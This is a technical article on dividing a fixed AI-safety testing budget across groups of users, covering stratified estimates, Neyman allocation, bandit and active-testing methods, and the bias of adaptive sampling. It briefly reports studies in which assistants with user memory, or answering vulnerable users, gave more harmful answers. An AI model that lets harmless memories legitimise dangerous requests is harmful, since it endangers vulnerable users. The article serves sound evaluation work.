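# Allocating a fixed safety evaluation budget across groups of users: sequential and bandit methods and the bias they introduce

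## User groups, test runs and what the budget is meant to find out

Evaluators test the safety of an AI assistant by holding conversations with it and counting how many go wrong. Each conversation costs money for computing time and for the person or second model that scores the result. If the assistant adapts to its users, by remembering earlier chats or reading a stored profile, the evaluator also has to decide who the test user should be, since advice that suits one person can harm another. Allocating a safety evaluation budget means deciding how many test conversations to run for each kind of user.

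An evaluator can fix the number of test runs for each group before testing starts. Under adaptive allocation, earlier outcomes influence which group the evaluator tests next. Adaptive methods come from survey sampling, sequential statistics and work on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. These methods can find many more failures on the same budget, but they can also bias the resulting failure rate estimates. Most experiments so far have allocated tests across prompts, scenarios or benchmark items, so applying their results to groups of users requires some care.

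A run is one test conversation with a simulated or real user profile, scored 1 if the assistant fails and 0 otherwise. The evaluator sorts the profiles into strata, which are non-overlapping groups based on, for instance, age, vulnerability or length of history with the assistant. The budget, B, is the total number of runs the evaluator can make, or their total cost. The allocation is the rule or list of numbers that sets how many runs each stratum receives. B is usually too small to test every stratum well, because failures are rare. If the assistant fails in an average of one run in 500 for a stratum, 500 runs there will show no failures more than a third of the time.

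### Failure rates differ from user to user

Dividing users into strata has little point if they all face the same risk. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested whether they do. They prepared 48 questions about health and personal finance, six on each of eight themes, modelled on Reddit posts seeking advice but containing no personal details. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advising then invented client profiles, and the researchers kept three at low, three at medium and three at high vulnerability for each theme. Three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the questions without seeing the profiles. A fourth model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with the profile in its prompt.

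Without a profile, the health answers averaged between 5.0 and 5.1, depending on the model. They averaged 5.1 to 5.4 with a low-vulnerability profile, 4.0 to 4.5 with a medium one, and 2.8 to 3.0 with a high one. The financial answers followed a similar pattern, averaging 5.4 to 5.8 at low vulnerability and 2.9 to 3.2 at high. In one case, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended a steady calorie deficit and weighing yourself once or twice a week. That is sensible advice for most people, but the profile described a 17-year-old who had just regained weight after anorexia, for whom counting calories and weighing can trigger a relapse.

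The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is less certain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts. The judge's instructions, reproduced in an appendix to *Safe for Whom?*, also let it score answers one point lower for high-vulnerability users and one point higher for low-vulnerability users than the rubric would otherwise give. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. The models also received no information about the users, so the experiment measured how the harm of a fixed answer varies with the reader. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question, the scores for high-vulnerability users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores that the judge gave without a profile.

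Counting failures on a seven-point scale requires a cutoff. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used the same seven-point scale and counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk. They scored 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, rating each conversation by its worst message. In 5,657 of the conversations, the user had disclosed something relevant in earlier chats. When the judge model received that history, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country.

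The finding on age is more useful for choosing strata. Without the history, age made almost no difference to the risk rating. With the history, conversations of users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to cross into the high-risk band as those of 18- to 25-year-olds, after adjustment for the kind of question and the original score. An evaluator who scored these conversations without the history would have concluded that age groups did not need separate testing. The percentages do not apply to users in general, because the donors were crowdworkers and the conversations with a history were already riskier than average.

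An assistant's adaptation to its user adds a separate risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that compares assistants with and without memory of the user on the same harmful requests. The memories came from the everyday chat histories of ten invented personas and contained nothing malicious. The researchers combined five language models with five memory systems, tested them on 750 base requests, and measured the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. An automatic detector identified the harmful answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

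Memory raised the failure rate for every combination of model and memory system. For GPT-4o the rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, which already failed 23.1% of the time without memory, it rose only to between 26.8% and 29.7%. The headline range of 15.8% to 243.7% refers to relative increases, not percentage points. Guo and colleagues explain the effect as "intent legitimation": a harmless fact about the user, such as a love of hiking, makes a dangerous question about fire look like a question about campfires.

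Another 1,986 requests were written to suit individual personas. With memory, the model Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the requests for Evan, whose history is mostly daily routine, and 37.1% of those for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant emotionally. Part of that gap comes from differences between the two sets of requests, since even without memory the rates were 6.6% for Evan and 15.8% for Deborah. But memory added about 7 points for Evan and about 21 for Deborah, so the persona probably matters too. All these rates are for requests that a safe assistant should refuse, and they are far higher than the rate at which ordinary users encounter failures.

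The evidence for treating length of history as a stratum is thinner. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with and without memory worked through the same emails in the same order, and the agents with memory accumulated more safety violations. However, the mix of emails changed along the way, so we cannot conclude from this comparison alone that risk grows as the history gets longer.

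All this gives the evaluator reason to divide users into finer groups, but the budget cannot support them. The profiles in Kempermann and colleagues have 14 factors, such as income, health and family situation. If each factor took only two values, there would be 16,384 kinds of user to cover for each question. Kempermann and colleagues concede that covering all combinations of users and scenarios may be intractable. They suggest giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations, which is a form of allocation, but they don't give numbers for it.

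### Stratum rates and the overall rate

Let h stand for any one of the strata. The stratum failure rate, p_h, is the probability that a run drawn from stratum h ends in failure. The population share, w_h, is the fraction of the user population that belongs to stratum h, and the shares add up to 1. The population failure rate, P, is the average of the stratum rates with the shares as weights:

P = Σ w_h × p_h

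The evaluator does not know the true rates. After holding n_h runs in stratum h and seeing f_h failures, the evaluator has only the observed rate f_h / n_h. Putting the observed rates in place of the true ones gives the stratified estimate of P:

estimate of P = Σ w_h × (f_h / n_h)

The number of runs in a stratum affects the precision of its observed rate but not the weight of that rate in the total. An evaluator can therefore test a small group heavily without making the assistant look worse overall, as long as the total weights each group's rate by that group's share.

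The formula is standard. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses it as a baseline for tracking a classifier's error rate when labels are expensive. *ReLE* (2026) applies it to a benchmark for Chinese language models, where the strata are areas of ability and each stratum's weight is its share of the benchmark's items. Those weights can be found exactly by counting items, but a team that tests groups of users has to get its shares from usage records or a survey, and extra runs won't correct errors in them.

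Weights are easy to choose without noticing. PS-Bench reports 14.5% for GPT-4o without memory, an average that weights the eight categories of harm equally, although the privacy category has 50 requests and the others have 100 each. Weighting by number of requests would give 15.2%. Neither figure uses the mix of requests real users send.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses red teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a system into bad behaviour. It argues that an attack success rate is a meaningful estimate only if the tester has stated which distribution the tests come from, under what conditions they run, and what counts as success. The same holds for p_h, which depends on which profiles and questions the evaluator draws within the stratum and on whether the judge sees the profile. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the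 high-risk rate for the same answers was well above the blind-scoring rate when scoring was informed. An evaluator should settle these choices before arguing about allocation, because every later calculation takes p_h as given.

### A running example

The running example uses invented numbers. An assistant has four strata of users, A to D. Most users are in A, where failures are very rare. Stratum D is tiny and has a high failure rate. The evaluator has a budget of B = 2,000 runs. The table compares proportional allocation, which gives each stratum its population share of the runs, with equal allocation, which gives each stratum 500.

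| Stratum | Population share | True failure rate | Runs (proportional) | Expected failures | Runs (equal) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2% | 1,400 | 2.8 | 500 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 1% | 400 | 4 | 500 | 5 |
| C | 0.08 | 5% | 160 | 8 | 500 | 25 |
| D | 0.02 | 15% | 40 | 6 | 500 | 75 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.04% | 2,000 | 20.8 | 2,000 | 106 |

The population failure rate is 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 15% = 1.04%. Strata C and D contain a tenth of the users and account for two thirds of this rate. Proportional allocation is expected to yield about 21 failures and equal allocation 106, five times as many from the same number of runs.

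Under equal allocation, dividing failures by runs gives 106 / 2,000, or 5.3%, about five times the true rate. The stratified estimate, which weights each group by its share of users, averages 1.04% under either allocation. Its accuracy depends on those shares. If D really made up 4% of users and A 68%, but the evaluator kept using the shares in the table, the true rate would be about 1.34% and the estimate would still average 1.04%.

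In practice, the evaluator sees only the shares. Deciding where to send the runs is difficult because the true rates are what the runs are supposed to reveal.

### Four aims for the same budget

"Test the assistant's safety" can mean at least four different jobs.

The evaluator may want to **estimate P**, for example to report a single figure to a regulator or to compare two versions of the assistant. Large strata matter even when nearly safe, because a small error in A's rate is multiplied by 0.70. Neyman allocation is the best division for this purpose. It gives each stratum runs in proportion to its share times its standard deviation.

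A developer who intends to fix the assistant may care more about **finding as many failures as possible**. If that were the only goal and the true failure rates were known, the best plan would be to send all 2,000 runs to D and collect about 300 failures. But the evaluator would learn nothing about the other 98% of users and could not estimate P. The 300 failures might also come from the same few faults.

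A third job is to **identify which strata exceed a tolerated rate**. Suppose the limit is 3%. Stratum A is easy to clear, because a group with a true rate of 3% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Stratum C is harder to classify, because its true rate is 5%, only two points above the limit. Proportional allocation gives it 160 runs, which leaves a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.7 points, too large to tell 5% from 3% with any confidence. Even 500 runs only reduce it to about one point. Much of the budget should therefore go to C, although D yields three times as many failures per run.

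Finally, the evaluator may only need to **show that at least one stratum exceeds the limit**, perhaps to block a release. This can take relatively few runs. Forty runs in D produce six failures on average, and a group that failed 3% of the time would produce six or more only about 0.1% of the time. But the evaluator would have to know to look in D. And failing to find a stratum above the limit does not show that every stratum is within it, because some may have had too few runs to reveal a problem.

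*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) works out the conflict between the first two aims for individual items rather than groups. It compares two searchers with the same fixed number of queries. One tries to find as many targets as possible, and the other tries to estimate the proportion of items that are targets. With one query left, the first should pick the item most likely to be a target, while the second should pick the item whose answer will, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the proportion. Those are often different items. For example, querying an item that is almost certainly a target would barely reduce the second searcher's uncertainty.

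Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that a rule which is good at finding failures is, in the long run, worse at naming the worst group than plain equal sampling. In their setting, a rule samples from several options, known as arms, collects a reward each time, and recommends one arm at the end. In safety testing, each arm is a stratum and the reward is a failure found, so the best arm is the worst group. A rule that collects close to the maximum reward takes very few samples from the arms that look poor, which leaves a fair chance that a bad early streak has hidden the best arm. The expected shortfall of its recommendation shrinks only as a power of the number of samples, whereas with equal sampling it shrinks exponentially.

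That result applies to large numbers of samples. Bubeck and colleagues also found that reward-maximizing rules can give the better recommendation when the number is small or moderate. It is unclear which case applies to 2,000 runs and four strata, so the theorem does not justify equal allocation in every test. It does mean that an evaluator cannot treat success at one aim as evidence of success at another.

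*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) scores reward collected and accuracy of estimation separately, and calls a rule Pareto optimal if no other rule does at least as well on both and strictly better on one. An evaluator can reject any rule that isn't Pareto optimal without deciding which aim matters more. Choosing among the remaining rules does require that decision, and the evaluator should make it before the first run, because early results will affect how later runs are allocated.

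## Dividing runs to estimate the overall failure rate

Suppose the evaluator chooses the first aim, which is to estimate P as precisely as possible with 2,000 runs. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a short calculation that gives the best way to divide the runs.

### Neyman allocation

A run in stratum h scores 1 with probability p_h and 0 otherwise, so its variance is s_h² = p_h(1 − p_h) and its standard deviation is s_h. The observed rate averages n_h independent runs, which divides the variance by n_h. The stratified estimate multiplies that rate by w_h, which multiplies its variance by w_h². If the evaluator fixes the numbers of runs in advance, the strata are independent of each other and their variances add up:

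Var(estimate) = Σ w_h² × s_h² / n_h

Adding one run to stratum h lowers this sum by w_h² s_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)), which is roughly the square of w_h s_h / n_h. As long as that ratio differs between strata, the evaluator gains by moving a run to the stratum where it is higher. The gains run out when the ratio is the same everywhere, so n_h must be proportional to w_h s_h. This is Neyman allocation:

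n_h = B × w_h s_h / Σ w_h s_h

The variance is then (Σ w_h s_h)² / B, the lowest possible for any division of B runs. The table applies this formula to the running example.

| Stratum | w_h | s_h | w_h × s_h | Runs (proportional) | Runs (equal) | Runs (Neyman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.0313 | 1,400 | 500 | 826 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.0199 | 400 | 500 | 525 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.218 | 0.0174 | 160 | 500 | 460 |
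| D | 0.02 | 0.357 | 0.0071 | 40 | 500 | 189 |
| Standard error of the estimate | | | | 0.22 points | 0.19 points | 0.17 points |

Proportional allocation would need about 3,390 runs to match the precision that Neyman allocation reaches with 2,000, and equal allocation would need about 2,410.

When failures are rare, s_h is close to the square root of p_h, so stratum D, which fails 75 times as often as stratum A, gets only eight times as many runs relative to its share of users. Stratum A still gets 826 runs, of which only one or two should fail. The whole test should find about 58 failures, roughly half as many as equal allocation would.

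Runs may also differ in price. If a run in stratum h costs c_h and B is a sum of money, the evaluator should compare the gain per unit of cost. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the resulting rule:

n_h = B × (w_h s_h / √c_h) / Σ w_h s_h √c_h

Suppose a run in D costs four times as much as a run elsewhere, perhaps because the assistant has to read a long history first. A budget worth 2,000 ordinary runs then buys 755, 480, 421 and 86 runs in A, B, C and D, and the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.19 points. Both versions of the rule are designed only for estimating P, so an evaluator who also wants guaranteed intervals for every stratum needs to divide the runs more evenly.

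### Learning the rates while testing

Neyman allocation requires s_h, which depends on the unknown p_h, but rough values can be good enough. Suppose the evaluator uses results from an earlier version of the assistant to guess rates of 0.5%, 2%, 3% and 10% for groups A to D. The guess for A is two and a half times the true rate, and the guesses for C and D are well below the true rates. The resulting allocation (1,018, 577, 281 and 124 runs) still gives a standard error of 0.18 points, barely above the minimum.

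An evaluator without earlier results can spend part of the budget on a pilot, giving every stratum a few runs to get first estimates of the standard deviations. A surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts failures before any runs, can partly replace the pilot. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, measured how much of the possible gain remains when the pilot uses part of the same budget. Each stratum was a single benchmark task, which a model may solve on one attempt and fail on the next. They collected 1,024 answers to each task from each of six Qwen models, which gave them near-exact success rates, and then simulated smaller two-stage evaluations.

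The two-stage method cut the variance by 12.8% compared with equal allocation at an average of 8 attempts per task, and by 33.6% at an average of 64. An allocation based on the true rates would have cut the variance by about 60% at either budget, so the method achieved about a fifth of the possible reduction at the smaller budget and a little over half at the larger one. It did worse than equal allocation in only one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 2.4%.

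Adaptive stratified sampling keeps updating the allocation, whereas a pilot uses the early results only once. *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (Jourdain and Etoré, 2007) describes a method in which the evaluator divides the budget into steps. At the start of each step, the evaluator recalculates the standard deviations from all the runs so far, gives every stratum at least one new run, and divides the rest according to the updated Neyman shares. If every estimated standard deviation is zero, the step uses proportional allocation. Jourdain and Etoré proved that, as the number of runs grows, the shares converge to the Neyman shares and the estimate becomes as precise as if the standard deviations had been known from the start.

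Jourdain and Etoré tried the method on the pricing of financial options, with a million simulated draws over 100 strata. Proportional allocation had a variance 1.6 to 61 times as large as the method's for one type of option and 58 to 249 times as large for another. The very large gains came from the put options, where about 90% of the strata in the case they analysed had an estimated variance of zero. They could show from the pricing formula that the outcome in those strata was constant. A safety evaluator cannot make that check, and a group of users with no failures so far may still have a failure rate above zero.

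Carpentier and Munos (2011), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo*, dealt with this uncertainty by treating each stratum as an arm of a bandit. Their algorithm, MC-UCB, samples every stratum twice and then always picks the one with the highest value of

(w_h / n_h) × (ŝ_h + b / √n_h)

where ŝ_h is the estimated standard deviation and b is a constant that the user sets. The term b / √n_h is an allowance for error, which is large after a few runs and shrinks as they accumulate. A stratum without failures has ŝ_h = 0, but the allowance keeps its index above zero, so the algorithm eventually returns to it.

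Carpentier and Munos compared the error of MC-UCB with that of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations. The ideal error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of samples. The excess error of MC-UCB shrinks at least as fast as n^(−4/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so it becomes negligible relative to the ideal error in a long enough test. In an option-pricing experiment with five strata and 100,000 draws, the excess was 35 to 41 times smaller than with equal allocation. It was also 7 to 8 times smaller than with the method of Jourdain and Etoré run in three steps, though Carpentier and Munos had tuned b for the problem.

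A budget of 2,000 runs is far from "long enough". *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012) gives a formula for the constant that makes the guarantee hold. With four strata and outcomes between 0 and 1, the constant is at least about 14. After 500 runs in a stratum, the allowance would still be above 0.6, while the largest true standard deviation in the example is 0.36, so the algorithm would hardly respond to the failures it found. An evaluator would have to choose a much smaller constant by judgement and do without the guarantee.

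The 2012 paper also proved that no adaptive method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses pass/fail strata, half of which have low failure rates that are hard to tell apart, and this closely resembles a safety evaluation. The paper also showed why finer strata can increase the error. Splitting the strata lowers the error of the ideal allocation but leaves fewer runs for estimating each stratum's standard deviation. In the paper's experiments with 200 and 2,000 draws, the error first fell as the number of strata grew and then rose again.

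### Variance-based allocation for noisy judges

Language models that act as judges often give the same answer different scores when asked repeatedly. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses adaptive allocation to decide how often to query the judge about each answer. Unlike Neyman's method, it aims to keep the largest error among all the answers small, so every answer counts equally.

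If the variances are known, the best next query goes to the answer with the highest s²/n, the variance of its average score so far. This leads to numbers of queries proportional to the variance s², whereas Neyman allocation uses w × s. For unknown variances, the algorithm (named ROBIN-HOOD) first queries every answer equally often. It then applies the same rule with an upper confidence bound in place of each variance. With K answers, Saha and colleagues proved that the largest error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

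√(Σ s_i² / B)

apart from logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over all K answers. This is the same order as with known variances. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, and it needs a long warm-up.

Saha and colleagues took 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, and had two small models score each answer 30 times on four qualities. The simulated algorithms drew from these stored scores. Compared with equal allocation, ROBIN-HOOD reduced the largest error by 16% to 36% with 50,000 queries and by 4% to 29% with 100,000, depending on the model and the quality. For the helpfulness scores of GPT-4.1 nano, for example, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.27 at the smaller budget and from 0.29 to 0.22 at the larger.

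ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations and lost in the other four, which only partly supports Saha and colleagues' conclusion that the method saves about half the queries. The result also depended on the warm-up, which took about 20 queries per answer in the main experiments, or 40% of the smaller budget. With a warm-up of about 11 queries per answer, the advantage over equal allocation had practically disappeared by 50,000 queries. The theorem's formula would require more than 380 per answer, several times the whole budget. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges that differ in price and reliability, and also uses deliberately high estimates of the variance.

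Applying the method to groups of users would cause two problems. First, it aims to estimate each stratum's rate with about the same precision, which would make the estimate of P less precise. In the running example, allocation by s² would give A 21 runs and D 1,364. Each stratum's rate would have a standard error of about one point, but the standard error of P would be 0.71 points, four times the minimum. Second, a group that shows no failures during the warm-up would receive no further runs as long as any other group had shown one. This is because ROBIN-HOOD multiplies the estimated variance, which would be zero for that group, by a safety factor, whereas MC-UCB adds an allowance to the estimated standard deviation.

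### When the pilot finds no failures

A pilot of a safe stratum usually finds no failures. If the evaluator in the running example gives each stratum 50 pilot runs, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.998^50, or 90%, for A and 0.99^50, or 61%, for B. The probability of seeing none in either stratum is 55%.

A plug-in rule, which treats the observed rates as the true ones, then assigns A and B a standard deviation of zero and sends the remaining 1,800 runs to C and D. A and B, which hold 90% of the users, stay at 50 runs each. Under the true rates, the standard error of this allocation is 0.53 points, more than twice that of proportional allocation. With no failures from A and B, the estimate centres on 0.70% instead of 1.04%, about a third too low. The evaluator would not notice, because the standard error calculated from the observed rates would be about 0.06 points, which would make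 the estimate look unusually precise.

The rule can also give A too many runs. If one of A's 50 pilot runs fails, A's estimated failure rate is 2%, ten times the true rate, and the rule gives A most of the remaining budget. A longer pilot doesn't solve the problem either, because A would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Economists have studied the same weakness in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. This happens when the groups have similar variances or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. The kurtosis of a run in A, where failures are rare, is about 500, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. *When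 and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to "trusting a small estimate" and discusses a trimmed rule that keeps the allocation away from the extremes.

**Smoothing** is the simplest remedy. Before calculating the allocation, the evaluator adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum, so zero failures in 50 runs count as 1 in 52, or 1.9%. Suppose the pilot finds 0, 0, 2 and 8 failures in strata A to D. The smoothed rates lead to a final allocation of 1,283, 367, 249 and 101 runs, with a standard error of 0.19 points instead of 0.53. The smoothed rate for A is far too high, but this does little harm because the extra runs go to the largest group. The evaluator leaves the imaginary results out of the final estimate.

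Shen and colleagues estimate from the data how strongly to smooth. They model the tasks as draws from one common distribution and estimate its shape from the whole pilot, so the planned variance stays positive even for a task that the language model always solved or always failed. They had 19 to 100 tasks per benchmark for estimating that distribution. Four groups of users would provide much less information, so the results would depend more on the evaluator's prior assumptions.

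*TS-Neyman* (2026) handles the uncertainty by randomly drawing a plausible variance for every stratum before each run, from the range consistent with the data so far. The algorithm then picks the stratum where one more run would help most if those variances were correct. In a test on real online comments, its error stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's and was 7% to 14% lower than under equal allocation. Plug-in rules with small pilots could do more than ten times worse.

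The evaluator can also set **minimum allocations**, though a small minimum may achieve little. One earlier method that Carpentier and Munos tested gives each stratum at least √n runs. For a budget of 2,000 that is 45 runs, fewer than in the pilot that went wrong above. A minimum tied to the population share protects better. If every stratum receives at least half its proportional allocation, each term in the variance formula is at most twice as large as under proportional allocation. The standard error is therefore at most √2 times as large, or 0.31 points in the example, whatever the pilot results. With these minimums, even the plug-in rule would give A 700 runs and B 200 after the pilot with 0, 0, 2 and 8 failures, for a standard error of 0.20 points. The minimums lose little precision when the pilot is informative, because the Neyman shares in the example already exceed all four.

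### New profiles or repeat runs

The calculations so far assume that every run in a stratum uses a new profile. The evaluator could instead write fewer profiles and hold several conversations with each. Repeated conversations show whether a failure is reproducible, but they are a poor way to estimate the failure rate.

Some profiles are more prone to failure than others; call the variance between their failure rates σ_b². The assistant may also fail in one conversation and succeed in the next with the same profile; call this variance σ_w². Together they make up the variance of a single run, so s_h² = σ_b² + σ_w². With m profiles and r runs each, the variance of the observed rate in the stratum is

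σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × r)

If the total number of runs, m × r, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, but the first term grows as m falls. So if new profiles cost nothing, one run per profile is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for prompts and responses.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between profiles, σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²). If the total number of runs is fixed, running each profile r times instead of once multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + (r − 1) × ICC. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC for questions rather than user profiles. They ran each question 64 times on the benchmarks GAIA, whose tasks require tools and several steps, and FRAMES, which tests search across documents.

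On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.30, so 70% of the variance came from inconsistency on the same question. GPT-5 with search had an ICC of 0.63 on that level and 0.77 on the easiest. But on FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), so the more accurate model was not always the more consistent one. At an ICC of 0.66, which GPT-4o had on the middle level of GAIA, running each question four times would triple the variance of the estimate compared with running each question once, for the same total number of runs. Two thousand runs would then give about as precise an estimate as 670 runs on separate questions.

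Mustahsan and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error that treats all repeats as independent. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, with 26 questions and 64 runs each, the formula would give a margin of ±1.2 points. The interval in their results table is wider, at ±5.6 points, because repeated runs do not add new questions to the sample. An evaluator who repeats profiles should calculate the standard error from the profile averages.

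In practice, profiles do cost something, especially if professionals write them. Let c_p be the cost of a new profile and c_r the cost of a run. The budget for the stratum is then m × (c_p + r × c_r), and the variance is smallest at

r = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_r) )

If a profile costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per profile is about two at an ICC of 0.66 and about five at 0.30. The evaluator can estimate the ICC from a pilot with repeated runs, but the estimate tends to be too high when there are only a few repeats. In the GAIA data, the ICC of 0.30 was estimated as 0.43 from only two runs per question.

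Other evaluations gave similar results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between new programming tasks and repeats. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

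Repeated runs are more useful when the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of cases, as Shen and colleagues did with their benchmarks. The σ_b² term then disappears, because the list is the whole population. User profiles are normally a sample of a much larger group, and a short list of them limits how precise the estimate can be, whatever the budget. Suppose stratum D had an ICC of 0.6 and only 24 profiles, the number of high-vulnerability profiles that Kempermann and colleagues kept. The standard error of its failure rate could never fall below 5.6 points, however many runs the evaluator paid for. With one run on each of 189 new profiles, it would be 2.6 points.

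## Active testing: choosing runs with a cheap predictor

Neyman allocation treats all runs in a stratum alike. If a cheap model can predict which conversations are likely to fail, the evaluator can also choose individual test cases. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for doing this. The evaluator has a large pool of untested items that cost money to score, and selects those that will help most in estimating a model's average error over the pool. For an assistant that adapts to its users, an item could be a user profile paired with a question.

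Active testing resembles active learning, in which a developer picks the most useful examples for training a model. Active testing measures a fixed model instead, so different items are useful. A model learns little from an item whose outcome is close to a coin toss, and active learning methods tend to avoid such items. But a test has to account for them, because their randomness contributes to the failure rate. When Kossen and colleagues selected test items by mutual information, a popular criterion in active learning, their estimates were worse than when they used a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

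Bias from selecting examples is also more harmful in testing than in training. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that this bias can help when training neural networks because it partly offsets overfitting. In testing, it has no such benefit and makes the reported error rate wrong.

### The testing loop

The evaluator first builds a surrogate model to predict how likely each item is to fail. In each round, the evaluator uses the surrogate to score the untested items and converts the scores into sampling probabilities. The evaluator then draws one item at random with these probabilities, tests it, and records the result and the item's probability. The evaluator can update the surrogate with the new result before the next round. At the end, the evaluator reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

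If the evaluator knew every item's loss (its error score) in advance, it would be best to sample items in proportion to their losses, and a single reweighted draw would give the exact average loss. In practice the evaluator can only predict the losses, so Kossen and colleagues sample in proportion to the expected loss.

For pass/fail runs, this rule has the same variance as random sampling from a large pool if the surrogate correctly predicts the probability p_i that item i will fail, but not the outcome itself. Sampling in proportion to p_i finds more failures, but failures among low-risk items get large weights, and the two effects cancel. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which for a pass/fail run is √p_i. For rare failures, this is close to Neyman's rule.

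On image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The results depended on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used the classifier under test as its own surrogate in one experiment, active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because standard neural networks estimate their uncertainty poorly. A random forest, a simpler model that makes different mistakes, gave the best estimates in that experiment. On CIFAR-100, another classifier's own predictions understated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, but a surrogate made up of several networks identified most of them.

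### Reweighting the results

Suppose the pool contains two items. The assistant fails on the first and passes on the second, so the true failure rate is 50%. The surrogate rates the first item as riskier, so the evaluator draws it with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The unweighted estimate of the failure rate would average 80%.

Inverse-probability weighting divides each result by N × q, where N is the number of items in the pool and q is the sampling probability of the item drawn. A failure on the first item counts as 1 / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and a pass on the second still counts as 0. The average is now 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, which is correct. The same happens in a pool of any size, because the probabilities cancel:

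Σ q_i × loss_i / (N × q_i) = (1/N) × Σ loss_i

The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, as long as every q_i is above zero, but a bad surrogate makes it less precise. If the evaluator had drawn the failing item with probability 0.2, a failure would count as 2.5 and the average would still be 0.5. The standard deviation of a single draw would be 1.0, compared with 0.5 for equal probabilities and 0.25 for the good surrogate.

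In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard version for samples in which no item appears twice. It divides each item's result by the probability that the sample includes that item. When the evaluator picks n_h of the N_h items in each stratum h at random, this probability is n_h / N_h, and the formula becomes the stratified estimate from the earlier sections.

Active testing also avoids repeats, but it draws items one at a time and the probabilities change along the way. Farquhar and colleagues start from the following estimate, which the evaluator can calculate after the m-th draw:

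a_m = (sum of the losses found before draw m) / N + loss_m / (N × q_m)

The first part covers the items already tested and the second estimates the contribution of the rest. Each a_m is unbiased, and so is their plain average, but the average gives early items too much weight because their losses appear in every later a_m. If the evaluator draws 2,000 items from a pool of 10,000 with equal probabilities, the first item gets a weight of 1.2 and the last a weight of 0.8, even though they should count equally.

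The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) corrects this by combining the a_m in different proportions. With M draws in total, the estimate is the average of v_m × loss_m, where

v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

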